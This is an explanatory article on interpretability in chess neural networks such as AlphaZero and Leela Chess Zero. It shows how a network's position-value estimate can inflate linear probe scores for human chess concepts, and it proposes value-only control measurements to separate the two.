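# Confounding between human chess concepts and position value in network probing

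## Chess networks, human concepts and probes

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its activations, the numbers its internal units produce while processing an input. A researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, records the activations, and fits a small, simple model (the probe) to predict some property of the input from them, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe also predicts well on inputs outside its training set, then a model that simple can extract the property from the activations.

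Chess suits probing because players have discussed concepts such as material advantage and king safety for centuries, and programmers long ago wrote functions that compute many of them quickly. Some of the strongest chess networks were also trained without human games, so any human concept found in them did not come from human examples. However, many of these concepts also predict who will win, and the network is trained to predict the winner, so a probe for a concept can score well by picking up the network's estimate of the result instead.

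### The network and its two outputs

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, set the pattern for most of the chess networks that researchers have probed. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single network that takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights. The part of the network called the policy head computes p, which gives a probability for each move. The value head computes v, a single number for the expected result of the game, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. A v of 0.4 could therefore mean that the side to move wins 50% of games, draws 40% and loses 10%, or that it wins 70%, loses 30% and never draws.

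Training starts from random weights and the rules of chess. The program plays against itself, and in each position a search procedure uses the current network to try out continuations and returns an improved set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, its result z becomes the target for the positions that occurred in it. The weights then move in the direction that reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

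The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. None of the terms involves king safety or bishops, so the network will represent such concepts only if they help with one of the two predictions or arise as a by-product of the architecture.

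Both heads draw on a shared trunk. In the version that researchers first probed, the trunk has 20 residual blocks, each of which adds the output of two convolution layers to its own input. The network's input is a stack of 8×8 grids that mark where each type of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it, along with castling rights and move counters. The program flips the board when Black is to move, so the grids always show it from the side of the player to move. Each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. The value head takes the activations of block 20 and applies one small convolution, one linear layer and a squashing function that keeps v between −1 and 1. By the last block, the trunk must therefore hold an estimate of the result that this short computation can extract.

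### Turning a concept into a number

The founding study of concept probing in chess is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2021 preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. A journal version appeared under the same title in 2022. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, written in advance, that maps the network's input to a number. The simplest example is the bishop pair, for which the function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

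The team wrote 116 such functions themselves, for concepts such as forks, pins, doubled pawns and whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. For broader concepts they used Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose older versions scored positions with a handwritten formula. As Silver and colleagues describe the 2016 version, the engine turns a position into a long list of features φ(s), gives each feature a weight w, and adds up the products: v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw. The sub-scores in that sum can be used directly as concepts. McGrath and colleagues took 93 of them from Stockfish 8, counting each variant by side and game phase separately. They chose that version because others had already compared its play with AlphaZero's. A current version would not work, because Stockfish has had no handcrafted evaluation since version 16.1, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of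 how language models evaluate chess positions.

The sub-scores that recur most often in probing work are these:

| Sub-score | What the function scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on the board, at point values that shift between middlegame and endgame |
| Mobility | The number of squares that the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces bearing on the squares around the king, the pawn shelter, penalties such as a flank without pawns |
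| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawns that can safely advance to attack a bigger piece, rook attacks through another piece |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, ranks 2 to 4 |
| Total | The whole evaluation, which takes in all the other sub-scores |

Most of them exist separately for White and for Black, and the figure that enters the evaluation is the difference:

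threats (difference) = threats (White) − threats (Black)

Evaluation code on a University of Vermont course page shows the same pattern. For each of pawns, mobility, threats, space and the king, it calls a function on the position, calls it again with colours reversed, and adds the first result minus the second to a running score. It also blends a middlegame and an endgame value according to how far the game has gone. McGrath and colleagues concentrated on these differences between the two colours.

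In Stockfish's labels, "total" can mean either the White-minus-Black form of any sub-score or the whole evaluation, and the two are easy to confuse. The whole evaluation is an engine's estimate of position value, so a probe for it is a probe for value, while a probe for the "total" form of mobility is not, at least by definition.

The sign of a label also depends on whose perspective it takes. AlphaZero's input represents the sides as the player to move and the opponent rather than White and Black, so McGrath and colleagues oriented the sides as "mine" and "opponent". If a researcher leaves the labels in White's frame while the network uses the mover's, every label with Black to move has the wrong sign. A linear probe cannot correct this, because it would have to multiply the activations by a side-to-move flag. Engine scores, reported in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), carry the same risk.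 According to *Beyond Accuracy*, many interfaces give them from White's perspective, while some tools give them from the side to move.

For plain material, these numbers closely match the concept a chess player has in mind. One of the hand-written functions counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. If the player to move has a queen, a rook, two bishops and five pawns (25 points) against a queen, a rook, a bishop, a knight and four pawns (24 points), the material difference is +1. The match is looser for king safety and threats, because each of these scores mixes facts about the board with a programmer's opinion of how much those facts matter. McGrath and colleagues concede that the choice of engine is arbitrary and that no grandmaster's judgement is equivalent to Stockfish's.

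The labels are also least reliable when captures or checks are pending, because the raw Stockfish evaluation is accurate only for quiet positions and the engine relies on further search to resolve the rest. The probing study labelled every position from its games, quiet or not. The largest errors of its probe for the total score included 12 positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be taken. In those cases the probe was arguably more accurate than the label.

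### Fitting the probe and scoring it

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human play. They computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for every position in those games, removed duplicates, and sampled from the rest. Each continuous concept had 100,000 positions for training the probe, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. AlphaZero's own games were also available, but using human games keeps the positions fixed while the network changes over training, so a change in the score cannot come from a change in the positions.

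The sampled positions are distinct, but some may come from the same game. Two such positions can fall on opposite sides of the split and may share most of their pawn structure and material. The leak is probably small, because 160,000 positions from 100,000 games average under two per game. A replication with a few thousand games would do better to split by game.

Many yes/no concepts are rare, so they needed another step. If only two positions in a hundred contain a pinned queen, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 98% of the time. The team therefore balanced each yes/no data set so that half the positions had the property, which cut the smallest training set to 50,363 positions. Balancing equalizes only the label frequencies, so positions where the player to move can take a queen may still be far better for that player, on average, than positions without such a capture.

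The probe is a weighted sum of one block's activations z, plus a constant:

g(z) = wᵀz + b for continuous concepts

g(z) = σ(wᵀz + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), for yes/no concepts

The team fitted each probe by choosing w and b to minimise the mean squared error between g(z) and the concept, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, making the probe sparse. They picked λ on the validation set, from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for continuous concepts and from 0.01 and 0.1 for yes/no ones. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, block and saved stage of training.

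With 16,384 weights and 100,000 training positions, there are only about six positions per weight, so the probe has to be constrained, here by making it sparse. A weak probe also makes the result easier to interpret, since a powerful one could compute the concept itself from the piece locations. But a sparse probe can miss information that is present in the network. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical channel that activates on the square of a capturable queen. The channel contains all the information, but spread over 64 squares. A sparse probe keeps only the squares where queens most often stand and misses the others, so a low score does not show that the concept is absent.

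For continuous concepts the score is R², the share of the concept's variance that the probe explains on the test positions:

R² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's value in a position, g is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average of c over the test set. A perfect probe scores 1, and a predictor that always answers with the average scores 0. If a material difference has a variance of 4 and the probe's mean squared error is 1, R² is 0.75. The team's probe for the Stockfish 8 total score got above that level from the middle of the trained network onwards.

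For yes/no concepts the score is accuracy corrected for guessing:

s = 2 × (number correct / M) − 1

with M test positions. Coin-flipping on a balanced set gives 0, perfect prediction gives 1, and 80% correct gives 0.6. (The preprint's printed formula omits the division by M, which the range from 0 to 1 requires.)

McGrath and colleagues write that this scaling allows direct comparison with R². The two scales agree at 0 and 1 but differ in between. On a balanced yes/no concept, a probe that gets 80% of positions right has a corrected accuracy of 0.6. Treating its yes/no answers as 1 and 0 gives a mean squared error of 0.2 against a variance of 0.25, so its R² is only 0.2. A bishop-pair probe with a corrected accuracy of 0.6 and a mobility probe with an R² of 0.6 have therefore not done equally well.

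### From AlphaZero to Leela

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) counts the AlphaZero study among the first papers on chess interpretability. Outsiders could not repeat it on the same network because, according to McGrath and colleagues, sharing AlphaZero's code and weights would be technically infeasible. Most later work has therefore used Leela Chess Zero, an open project in which volunteers supply the computing power for AlphaZero-style self-play. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated the probing on Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture of 20 residual blocks, using eight yes/no concepts and one set of random labels. Their results were very similar to AlphaZero's. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*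 (2025) still uses AlphaZero, extracting new concepts from it and teaching them to four grandmasters.

Current Leela networks use the transformer architecture of language models, with the 64 squares in place of words. The version that most studies use has 15 layers, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that it has about 109 million parameters. It has 768 activations per square, or 49,152 per layer, three times as many as AlphaZero. A probe trained on a whole layer with the original 100,000 positions would have about two positions per weight, so a study of Leela needs more data, a stronger penalty, or probes that take one square at a time.

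Leela's training targets are nearly the same as AlphaZero's. According to Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, this network learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model, not from its own games. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, confirm that it has a policy head and a value head, and that the value head is trained to predict the final result of the game. Game results could therefore influence Leela's activations in the same way as AlphaZero's.

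### Decodable, represented, used

Suppose a probe for king safety reaches an R² of 0.7 at some block. People draw three different conclusions from such a score, and each requires different evidence.

The weakest claim a probe can support is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a linear function of the activations predicts it on new positions. The test score establishes this directly. It shows that the information is accessible, not that it is new, since every concept is a function of the position and the network takes the position as input. McGrath and colleagues make this precise with predictive V-information, which measures how much information a limited observer can extract. For an observer restricted to linear functions, it is proportional to the R² of the best such function.

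The score does not establish the stronger conclusion that the network represents the concept, meaning that some internal quantity tracks king safety itself, even in positions where the features that usually accompany king safety are absent. McGrath and colleagues write that a high score is "only a proxy of concept encoding" and that the probe may have found a confounder instead of the concept. Testing on held-out positions does not rule this out, because a confounder that tracks the concept in one sample of human games tracks it just as well in the next. Position value is an obvious candidate for such a confounder. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) studied small chessboards in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, and suggest that material appears early in training most likely because it is a simple and highly predictive proxy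 for who will win.

The strongest conclusion is that the network uses the concept, so that its moves or evaluation would change if the internal quantity changed. That is a causal claim, and the journal version of the AlphaZero study acknowledges that methods of this kind show only correlation. In work on Leela, Sandmann and colleagues trained probes to test whether future moves are decodable. They then tested whether this information affects the network's output by replacing the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position and measuring how far the odds of the correct move fell. Both tests were positive even on puzzles where the network finally chose the wrong move, so a quantity can influence the output and still be outweighed.

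The wording in published papers often shifts from one of these claims to another. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a 2022 study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, treats a probe's test performance as a measure of how well the model encoded a concept, though it also subtracts the performance on a random control. McGrath and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero develops representations related to human concepts, on the stated assumption that a concept is represented when it can be linearly predicted from a layer. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) cited their study as showing that concepts like material advantage "were linearly represented", without mentioning the assumption.

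## How position value alone can produce a good probe score

A probe can score fairly well on a concept even when the layer's only information about it is an estimate of who is winning. The score depends mainly on how strongly the concept correlates with position value across the test positions.

### A layer that encodes only value

Let c be a concept such as material difference, and let v be the network's own estimate of position value. Suppose that some weighted sum of a layer's activations gives v exactly, and that the layer has no other linear information about c, so that any weighted sum uncorrelated with v is uncorrelated with c as well. The best a linear probe can do in such a layer is to recover v and rescale it:

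g = βv + b

With the constant b set to match the averages, the mean squared error of this prediction is

Var(c) − 2β Cov(c, v) + β² Var(v)

The error is smallest when β = Cov(c, v) / Var(v). What remains is then Var(c)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between c and v. Since R² is 1 minus the error divided by Var(c),

R² = ρ²

Suppose the material difference has a standard deviation of 2 pawns, the network's estimate v has a standard deviation of 0.5, both average zero, and their correlation is 0.7. The best β is 0.7 × 2 / 0.5 = 2.8, so when v is 0.5 the probe predicts an advantage of 1.4 pawns. Its mean squared error is 2.04 against a variance of 4, which gives an R² of 0.49 even though the layer has no representation of material. A correlation of 0.5 would give an R² of 0.25, and one of 0.9 would give 0.81.

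In a real layer, position value alone can produce a score below or above ρ². AlphaZero's value head applies a nonlinear step to the last block's activations before its own linear layer, so a probe may not recover v exactly. If a linear function recovers only a share q of the variance in v, and the layer is related to c only through v, the score falls to qρ². With q at 0.8, a score of 0.49 becomes 0.39. The score can exceed ρ² if the layer holds several functions of v, such as v and v², because a probe can combine them to fit a curved relationship between v and c. The highest possible score is then the share of c's variance explained by the average of c at each level of v, which is at least ρ².

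### Yes/no concepts

Suppose half the positions in a data set have some yes/no property. Suppose also that the network's value estimate, taken before the value head's final squashing function confines it between −1 and 1, is normally distributed with variance 1 within each half, and that its average is higher by d in the positions with the property. A probe that uses only value does best with a cut-off halfway between the two averages. It then classifies a position correctly with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With d = 1 this is Φ(0.5), or 69%, and the guessing-corrected score is 0.38.

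| Gap d between the averages | Accuracy from value alone | Guessing-corrected score | R² of value for the 0/1 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 77% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The last column is the squared correlation between value and the label, d²/(d² + 4). It is the column to compare with the R² of a continuous concept.

Balancing the labels leaves the gap d unchanged but strengthens the correlation between label and value. If 2% of positions in the raw games have the property and d is 1, the correlation is 0.14 in the raw games and 0.45 in the balanced set. The balanced set is the relevant sample, so a researcher who measures the correlation in the raw games could wrongly dismiss it as negligible.

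Held-out test positions have the same correlation between the concept and position value, so they reproduce the score. With 30,000 independent test positions and a true correlation of 0.7, sampling error in R² has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the value-only probe's test score will be very close to 0.49. McGrath and colleagues concede that with their own probes "we cannot tell if we are getting a confounder or the concept itself".

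### Why chess concepts correlate with value

Most of the concepts in these studies help a player win, and many were included for that reason. Stockfish's programmers kept each sub-score in the handcrafted evaluation because it improved the evaluation, so studies that use the sub-scores as concepts are using components of a value estimate.

Suppose an evaluation is the sum of six sub-scores with equal variance. If the six are independent, each has a correlation of 0.41 with the sum, and a probe that reads only the sum gets an R² of 0.17 for every one of them. In real games the sub-scores are positively correlated, because a player who outplays the opponent tends to win a pawn, get the more active pieces and have the safer king in the same game. If each pair of sub-scores has a correlation of 0.3, the R² from the sum alone rises to 0.42. A concept with no effect on the result would also correlate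 with value if good players tended to bring it about.

A player may also give up material for compensation such as an attack, which weakens the correlation between material and position value. The blog Chess for All Ages (2013) quotes the chess author Larry Kaufman on how to express a pawn's worth in rating points. Kaufman found this tricky because a side may be ahead in material either because it outplayed the opponent or because the opponent sacrificed material. To get a figure, he assumed that the player who is behind has 50% compensation on average, which he called "fair but arbitrary". Material predicts position value less well in collections of games with more gambits and sacrifices.

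The probe score also depends on the form of the label. Both value and a "White minus Black" score compare the two sides, so when a concept helps the side that has more of it, the difference tends to have the same sign as value. Suppose that White's and Black's threat scores each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, because sharp positions offer threats to both players. Suppose also that their correlations with value for White are 0.4 and −0.4, respectively. The difference between the two scores then has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with value. A value-only probe therefore gets an R² of 0.16 for White's threats and 0.64 for the difference. The value confound is thus likely to be strongest for differences, the form of label on which McGrath and colleagues concentrated.

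### The data set sets the size of the correlation

Once the network's weights are fixed, c and v are both functions of the position, so the correlation between them depends only on which positions are in the dataset. A researcher can change it by choosing different positions, without changing the network.

A collection might contain only four kinds of position: the player to move is a knight ahead and winning, a knight behind and losing, a knight ahead but about to be checkmated, or a knight behind with a winning attack. Material is +3 or −3, and position value v is +0.6 or −0.6. If the first two kinds make up 45% of the collection each and the last two 5% each, the correlation between material and v is 0.8, and a value-only probe scores 0.64. If each kind makes up a quarter, the correlation is zero, and the same probe fitted to the same network scores zero.

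Selection in real studies is less drastic but has a similar effect. When McGrath and colleagues estimated how much each piece contributes to AlphaZero's value output, they used only positions in which at least one piece count differed between the two sides. This is sensible for estimating piece values, but it changes how much material varies, so a correlation measured on that subset may not match the one in the full set on which they trained the concept probes. Any figure for the value confound therefore needs to come from the probe's own test positions.

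The correlation also depends on whose estimate of value is used, and a probe has access only to the network's, which changes during training. McGrath and colleagues fitted AlphaZero's value output with a weighted combination of six Stockfish sub-scores. The weights on material and space were the first to differ significantly from zero, at 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility mattered substantially only from about 32,000 steps. If a half-trained network evaluates positions mostly by counting pieces, its v may follow material more closely than the players' true prospects do.

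### Other confounders, and probes that mix signals

Like value, game phase can stand in for a concept. The number of squares White's pieces attack falls as pieces leave the board, so a probe for White's mobility can get part of its score from the amount of material left. Probing for the difference between White's and Black's mobility largely removes this problem, because losing pieces lowers both, but the difference is more confounded with value. Other concepts can also act as stand-ins. For example, a probe for king safety might respond to whether the enemy queen is on the board.

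When a layer encodes value and a second quantity uncorrelated with it, their contributions to the probe's score add. If value has a correlation of 0.7 with the concept and the second quantity has one of 0.3, the best probe scores 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A score above ρ², the squared correlation between value and the concept, is therefore evidence that the probe uses something besides a linear reading of value, though not necessarily the concept itself.

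A probe can rely on value even when the layer also contains the concept. Suppose the concept c and value v each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7, and the layer carries v exactly but c only with added noise of variance 1. A probe using only the noisy signal would get an R² of 0.50. The best probe gives the noisy signal a weight of 0.34 and value a weight of 0.46, and gets 0.66. It uses value because fitting only minimises prediction error, and value reduces that error. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues more generally that it is difficult to train a classifier that uses no spuriously correlated features, whatever the task.

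The AlphaZero study also used a sparsity penalty. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeats an older statistical result that this kind of penalty selects arbitrarily from groups of correlated features. In a chess network, a threat signal spread over many squares needs many nonzero weights, while a compact value signal may need few, so the penalty can favour value even where the threats are fully present. A probe's selected activations are therefore poor evidence about which of two correlated quantities the network encodes.

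### Does computing value require the concept?

An obvious reply is that the network must compute v from its input, which is only piece locations and a few counters. It is hard to see how it could evaluate positions well without computing which side has more material or whose king is in danger. If it does compute these, the concepts are in the network after all, and they correlate with value because the network uses them to compute it.

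McGrath and colleagues report some evidence that fits this view. For threats, the R² of their probe peaks in an early block of the trained network and then drops steeply in later ones. They take this to mean that the network uses threats as an intermediate result that does not feed directly into the value or policy calculation. Value alone would not easily explain this pattern, because the value estimate must be available at the last block, where the value head takes its input.

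But a network's ability to compute value doesn't guarantee what the reply claims, because different calculations can lead to the same v. For example, a network could add 9.3 for its own queen on d4 and 8.8 for one on a1, assign values in the same way to every other piece on every square, and subtract the corresponding values for the opponent's pieces. This single weighted sum would give a tolerable evaluation. It would correlate very strongly with the plain material difference, in which every queen counts as 9, but the network would never compute that difference as a separate quantity. King safety allows even more alternatives, because Stockfish's particular mixture of attackers, pawn shelter and penalties is one programmer's formula among many that would predict mating attacks.

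McGrath and colleagues report that their probes could predict each side's piece count from the input and every layer, at all stages of training. The difference between the two counts became predictable only after training, and was more predictable in deeper layers. They conclude that the later layers encode the material difference compactly and that the probe uses a specific evaluation of material instead of piece locations. But an estimate of position value would give the same pattern, because it too is absent before training, compact, and more accurate in deeper layers.

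The argument also cannot distinguish concepts that the network needs from labels that merely correlate with winning. Suppose a researcher labels each position by whether the player to move has the higher rating. The network never receives the ratings, and two copies of the same position can have different labels. The probe would still do better than chance, because stronger players get better positions more often. That score would not show that the network computes ratings to evaluate the position.

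The claim that a network computes a concept on the way to value is thus a testable hypothesis about that particular concept and network. If the network represents king safety separately from value, a probe should still predict what remains of king safety after value is regressed out. The probe should also do better in the trained network than in suitable baselines, and keep working on positions where king safety and value diverge. If the network also uses its representation of king safety, changing the activations along that concept direction should change its moves or evaluation.

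### The general debate about probe accuracy

Researchers who probe language models raised similar doubts earlier. Belinkov (2021) reviewed their work in *Probing Classifiers* and found that they took a good score as evidence of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable its information was, often without defining these terms. Some also inferred from a linear probe's success which features the model uses. Belinkov's main objection is that researchers train the probe separately from the model and use the model only to produce activations, so the model's original task plays no part in the experiment. This omission matters especially in chess, because part of the original task is to predict the winner.

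Belinkov argues that probing, with proper controls, supports relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another, though absolute claims about quality seem difficult to make. He also argues that interventions may show which properties a model uses.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find a property that a model doesn't need for its task. Their models learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision, and another set on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. For one architecture, the probe identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from the past-tense model and 82.9% from the mixed-tense model, where guessing gives 50%. Much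 of the information came from pretrained word vectors. With random initial word vectors, accuracy for that architecture fell to about 63%, again nearly the same for both models.

They also built an artificial task in which a model had to check whether two strings begin with the same letter, and scattered an irrelevant letter at random through half the strings. A probe detected this letter well above chance, though less easily in smaller networks. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reports a comparable result for images, in which a linear probe could read the colour of clothing pictures from a network's activations even when the colours were random with respect to the task.

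These experiments concern a different failure from the value confound. In them, the property was encoded in the activations but the model did not need it, whereas in the value-only layer the probe succeeds even though the concept is not separately encoded. Both failures support Ravichander and colleagues' caution that a probe indicates only that "some property correlated with" the target is encoded.

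The closest experimental parallel to the value confound comes from image recognition. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 objects, such as dogs and cars, on the activations of an image classifier. For each object, they collected 50 images that the probe wrongly classified as containing it. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives and tested it on images of the real object. These second probes averaged 74% accuracy without training on any image of the object, against 81% for the standard probes (0.48 and 0.62 after correcting for guessing). The weights of the two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for two related objects, sink and toilet.

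The result probably overstates how well a probe could score from unrelated cues alone, because the images for the second probe were selected using the first, which had been trained on the object. The probes also had only 100 training images each, compared with 100,000 positions in the AlphaZero study, and more data might have improved the standard probes. Even so, 74% is a high score for a probe trained without examples of its target.

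*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for concepts in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer, assuming that if a model "truly understands a concept", some direction in its activation space should separate positions with the concept from positions without it. That may well be right, but finding such a direction does not establish understanding. If the concept helps a player win, the direction that tracks position value will also separate the two groups, at least on average.

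The standard check against over-interpretation does not detect this confound. As Belinkov explains, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which the researcher replaces the labels with random ones and subtracts the probe's score on those from its score on the real labels. McGrath and colleagues ran a control of this type, and their probes scored zero on random labels everywhere, which shows that the probes were not memorising. But random labels are uncorrelated with position value, so a probe that reads only value also passes the control. It scores 0.49 on the concept and zero on the random labels, so the subtraction leaves the full 0.49.

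## Measuring how closely each concept tracks value

Random labels cannot reveal the value confound, so a researcher has to measure it directly, and can do so before fitting any probe. The researcher records a single number for the value of each position in the probe's data set, then uses the training positions to fit a function that predicts the concept from that number alone. The function's score on the test positions is the concept's value-only score. It is computed in the same way as the probe's score, with R² for a continuous concept and guessing-corrected accuracy for a yes/no one.

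If a probe for material reaches an R² of 0.62 but position value alone predicts material with an R² of 0.60, the probe's score is almost no evidence that the network represents material. If a probe for doubled pawns reaches 0.50 and value alone reaches 0.02, the probe must be using something besides value, though that could still be game phase rather than doubled pawns.

The concept and the value measure must be scored from the same player's point of view. If the concept is scored for the player to move but the engine's evaluations are for White, the relationship between them when White is to move roughly cancels the opposite relationship when Black is to move. The value-only score for material then falls to about zero, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that there is no confound.

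### Which measure of value to use

The network's own value head is the best default source of position values. A probe can read only what the network has computed, so the network's estimate, v, is the one that could confound the probe's results, even if it is inaccurate. Using v takes no extra computation, because the forward pass that produces the activations also produces v. Since v changes during training, the researcher has to repeat the measurement for every saved checkpoint.

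The network's v can differ from the true expected result. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, trained an AlphaZero-style network on Breakthrough, a game where each side tries to get one piece to the far row. He sorted positions into nine groups by the network's evaluation and had the program play them out. In the group with an average evaluation of 0.45, the player to move won 64% of games. Breakthrough has no draws, so the other 36% were losses and the expected result was 0.28. The win rate still rose with each higher group, so the network ranked the groups correctly but overstated the moderate advantages.

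Using the actual game result as the value measure understates the confound, because one result is a very noisy sample of the expected result and the noise weakens every correlation. If v is an accurate expected result for the games in question, a concept's correlation with the result equals its correlation with v times the ratio of v's standard deviation to that of the results. With 35% draws and wins and losses equally common, results have a standard deviation of 0.81. If v has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.7 with material, the correlation between material and the result is only 0.43. Replacing v with the result therefore lowers the value-only score from 0.49 to 0.19.

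A strong engine's deep search score is closer to a position's true value, but it reflects tactics that the network misses in a single pass. If the network underrates sacrifices, its v follows material more closely than the search score does, so the search score understates how closely material tracks v. For a concept such as a mating threat, the search score can overstate the relationship, because the search detects the mate and the network may not. According to *Chess AI* (2021), the neural network in Stockfish 12 learned to predict the output of the handcrafted evaluation at moderate search depth. This training may partly explain any correlation between its scores and the handcrafted sub-scores.

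Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, compared Stockfish and Leela on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both evaluations favoured White, but Stockfish's depended much more on a white rook than on the black queen, while Leela's depended on the two about equally. This is only one position, but it is a reason not to assume that material correlates equally with every engine's score.

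The handcrafted total is the worst choice when the concepts are its own sub-scores, because they correlate partly as a result of the total being calculated from them. Halfway through an exchange of queens, the material score and the handcrafted total both show one side a queen ahead, while AlphaZero's value estimate may already account for the recapture. Such positions raise the correlation of material with the total but not with AlphaZero's estimate, which is the value a probe could be detecting.

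A careful study would report two value-only scores, one from the value head and one from a deep search. The second is useful because the trunk may hold information about who is winning that the value head does not output.

### Fitting a curve instead of a line

The simplest value-only predictor is a straight line, but it can miss much of the relationship between a concept and value. One reason is that v cannot exceed 1, while a material advantage can keep growing after the game is effectively won. By contrast, as Spinnato points out, engine scores in centipawns have no upper limit, and engines often represent a forced mate by an arbitrarily large constant. A few such scores can dominate a squared-error fit.

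Spinnato converts a centipawn score s to a winning probability with the mapping that the chess site Lichess uses:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 s))

Taking 2p − 1 puts the result on the scale of v. An advantage of 5 pawns (500 centipawns) gives a v of 0.73, and another 9 pawns raise it only to 0.99.

Suppose the material difference in a collection of positions is 0, ±1, ±5 or ±14, with all seven values equally common, and v follows exactly from material by this formula. Then v determines the material difference exactly, yet the best straight-line fit between them has an R² of only 0.91. A probe may do better than this fit, because the input to the squashing function, the value head's last step, is proportional to material in this example. If the trunk represents that input linearly, a probe can read it and reach an R² of 1. A researcher who relied on the straight-line fit would wrongly attribute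 the extra 0.09 to a separate representation of material.

Sorting positions by v avoids this problem. The researcher divides 100,000 training positions, in order of v, into 50 groups of 2,000 and calculates the concept's average in each group. The prediction for a test position is the average of the group whose range includes its v. With so many positions per group, there is almost no overfitting. If the value head outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, the predictor should use all three, because two positions with the same v can have very different probabilities of a draw.

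Fitting a curve instead of a straight line matters even more for labels that ignore which side has the advantage. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) labels a position "queen advantage" if exactly one player has a queen, regardless of which. By symmetry, this label has roughly zero correlation with v, so a straight line would show no confound. But these positions may well be more one-sided than others, and if so, the size of v predicts the label. A linear probe can use this relationship if one unit is active when the player to move is ahead and another when the opponent is ahead, since adding the two gives the size of the advantage.

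The curve gives the highest score a predictor could get from the chosen value measure alone. A linear probe may not be able to fit this curve, so the value-only score can overstate how much value contributed to a particular probe's result. For a control, overstating this contribution is safer than understating it.

### AlphaZero's value as a function of concepts

The best-known numbers on concepts and value in chess come from a regression in the opposite direction. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value output from concepts:

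v̂ = tanh(wᵀc + b)

Here c is a list of concept values for the position, w holds one weight per concept, and tanh is the squashing function used at the end of AlphaZero's value head. The team fitted w and b on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000, separately for each saved stage of training. They minimised the average absolute difference between v̂ and v (the L1 loss) because fitting with squared error systematically underestimated the piece weights. Squared error probably does this because it gives great influence to positions where one side is a queen ahead but about to lose that advantage. For a value-only score, however, squared error is the right choice because R² is computed from it.

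"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first fits a linear model that predicts the network's value from only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the model's weights are close to the textbook piece values. This is good evidence that AlphaZero's value depends on material roughly as a chess teacher would expect. A probe could therefore recover a good deal of the material difference from value alone.

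The second version used six Stockfish 8 sub-scores, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights are comparable. In the preprint, material starts to matter at about 16,000 steps, well before king safety, threats and mobility do at about 32,000. Space gets a comparatively low weight that emerges late, and imbalance, a score for particular combinations of pieces, gets a small negative one. The journal version gives an earlier date of 2,000 steps for material and space, which is when their weights first differ significantly from zero. The two accounts of material are compatible, since with 100,000 positions a weight can be statistically significant long before it is large. The two accounts of space are harder to reconcile.

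A concept with a small weight can still be confounded with value. Each weight measures what a concept adds when the other five are already in the formula, while the confound depends on the concept's own correlation with value. Suppose v has a correlation of 0.8 with material and depends on nothing else in the formula, and space has a correlation of 0.6 with material. Space then gets a weight of zero, but its correlation with v is still 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and value alone predicts it with an R² of 0.23. McGrath and colleagues' small weight on space therefore does not show how confounded a space probe is.

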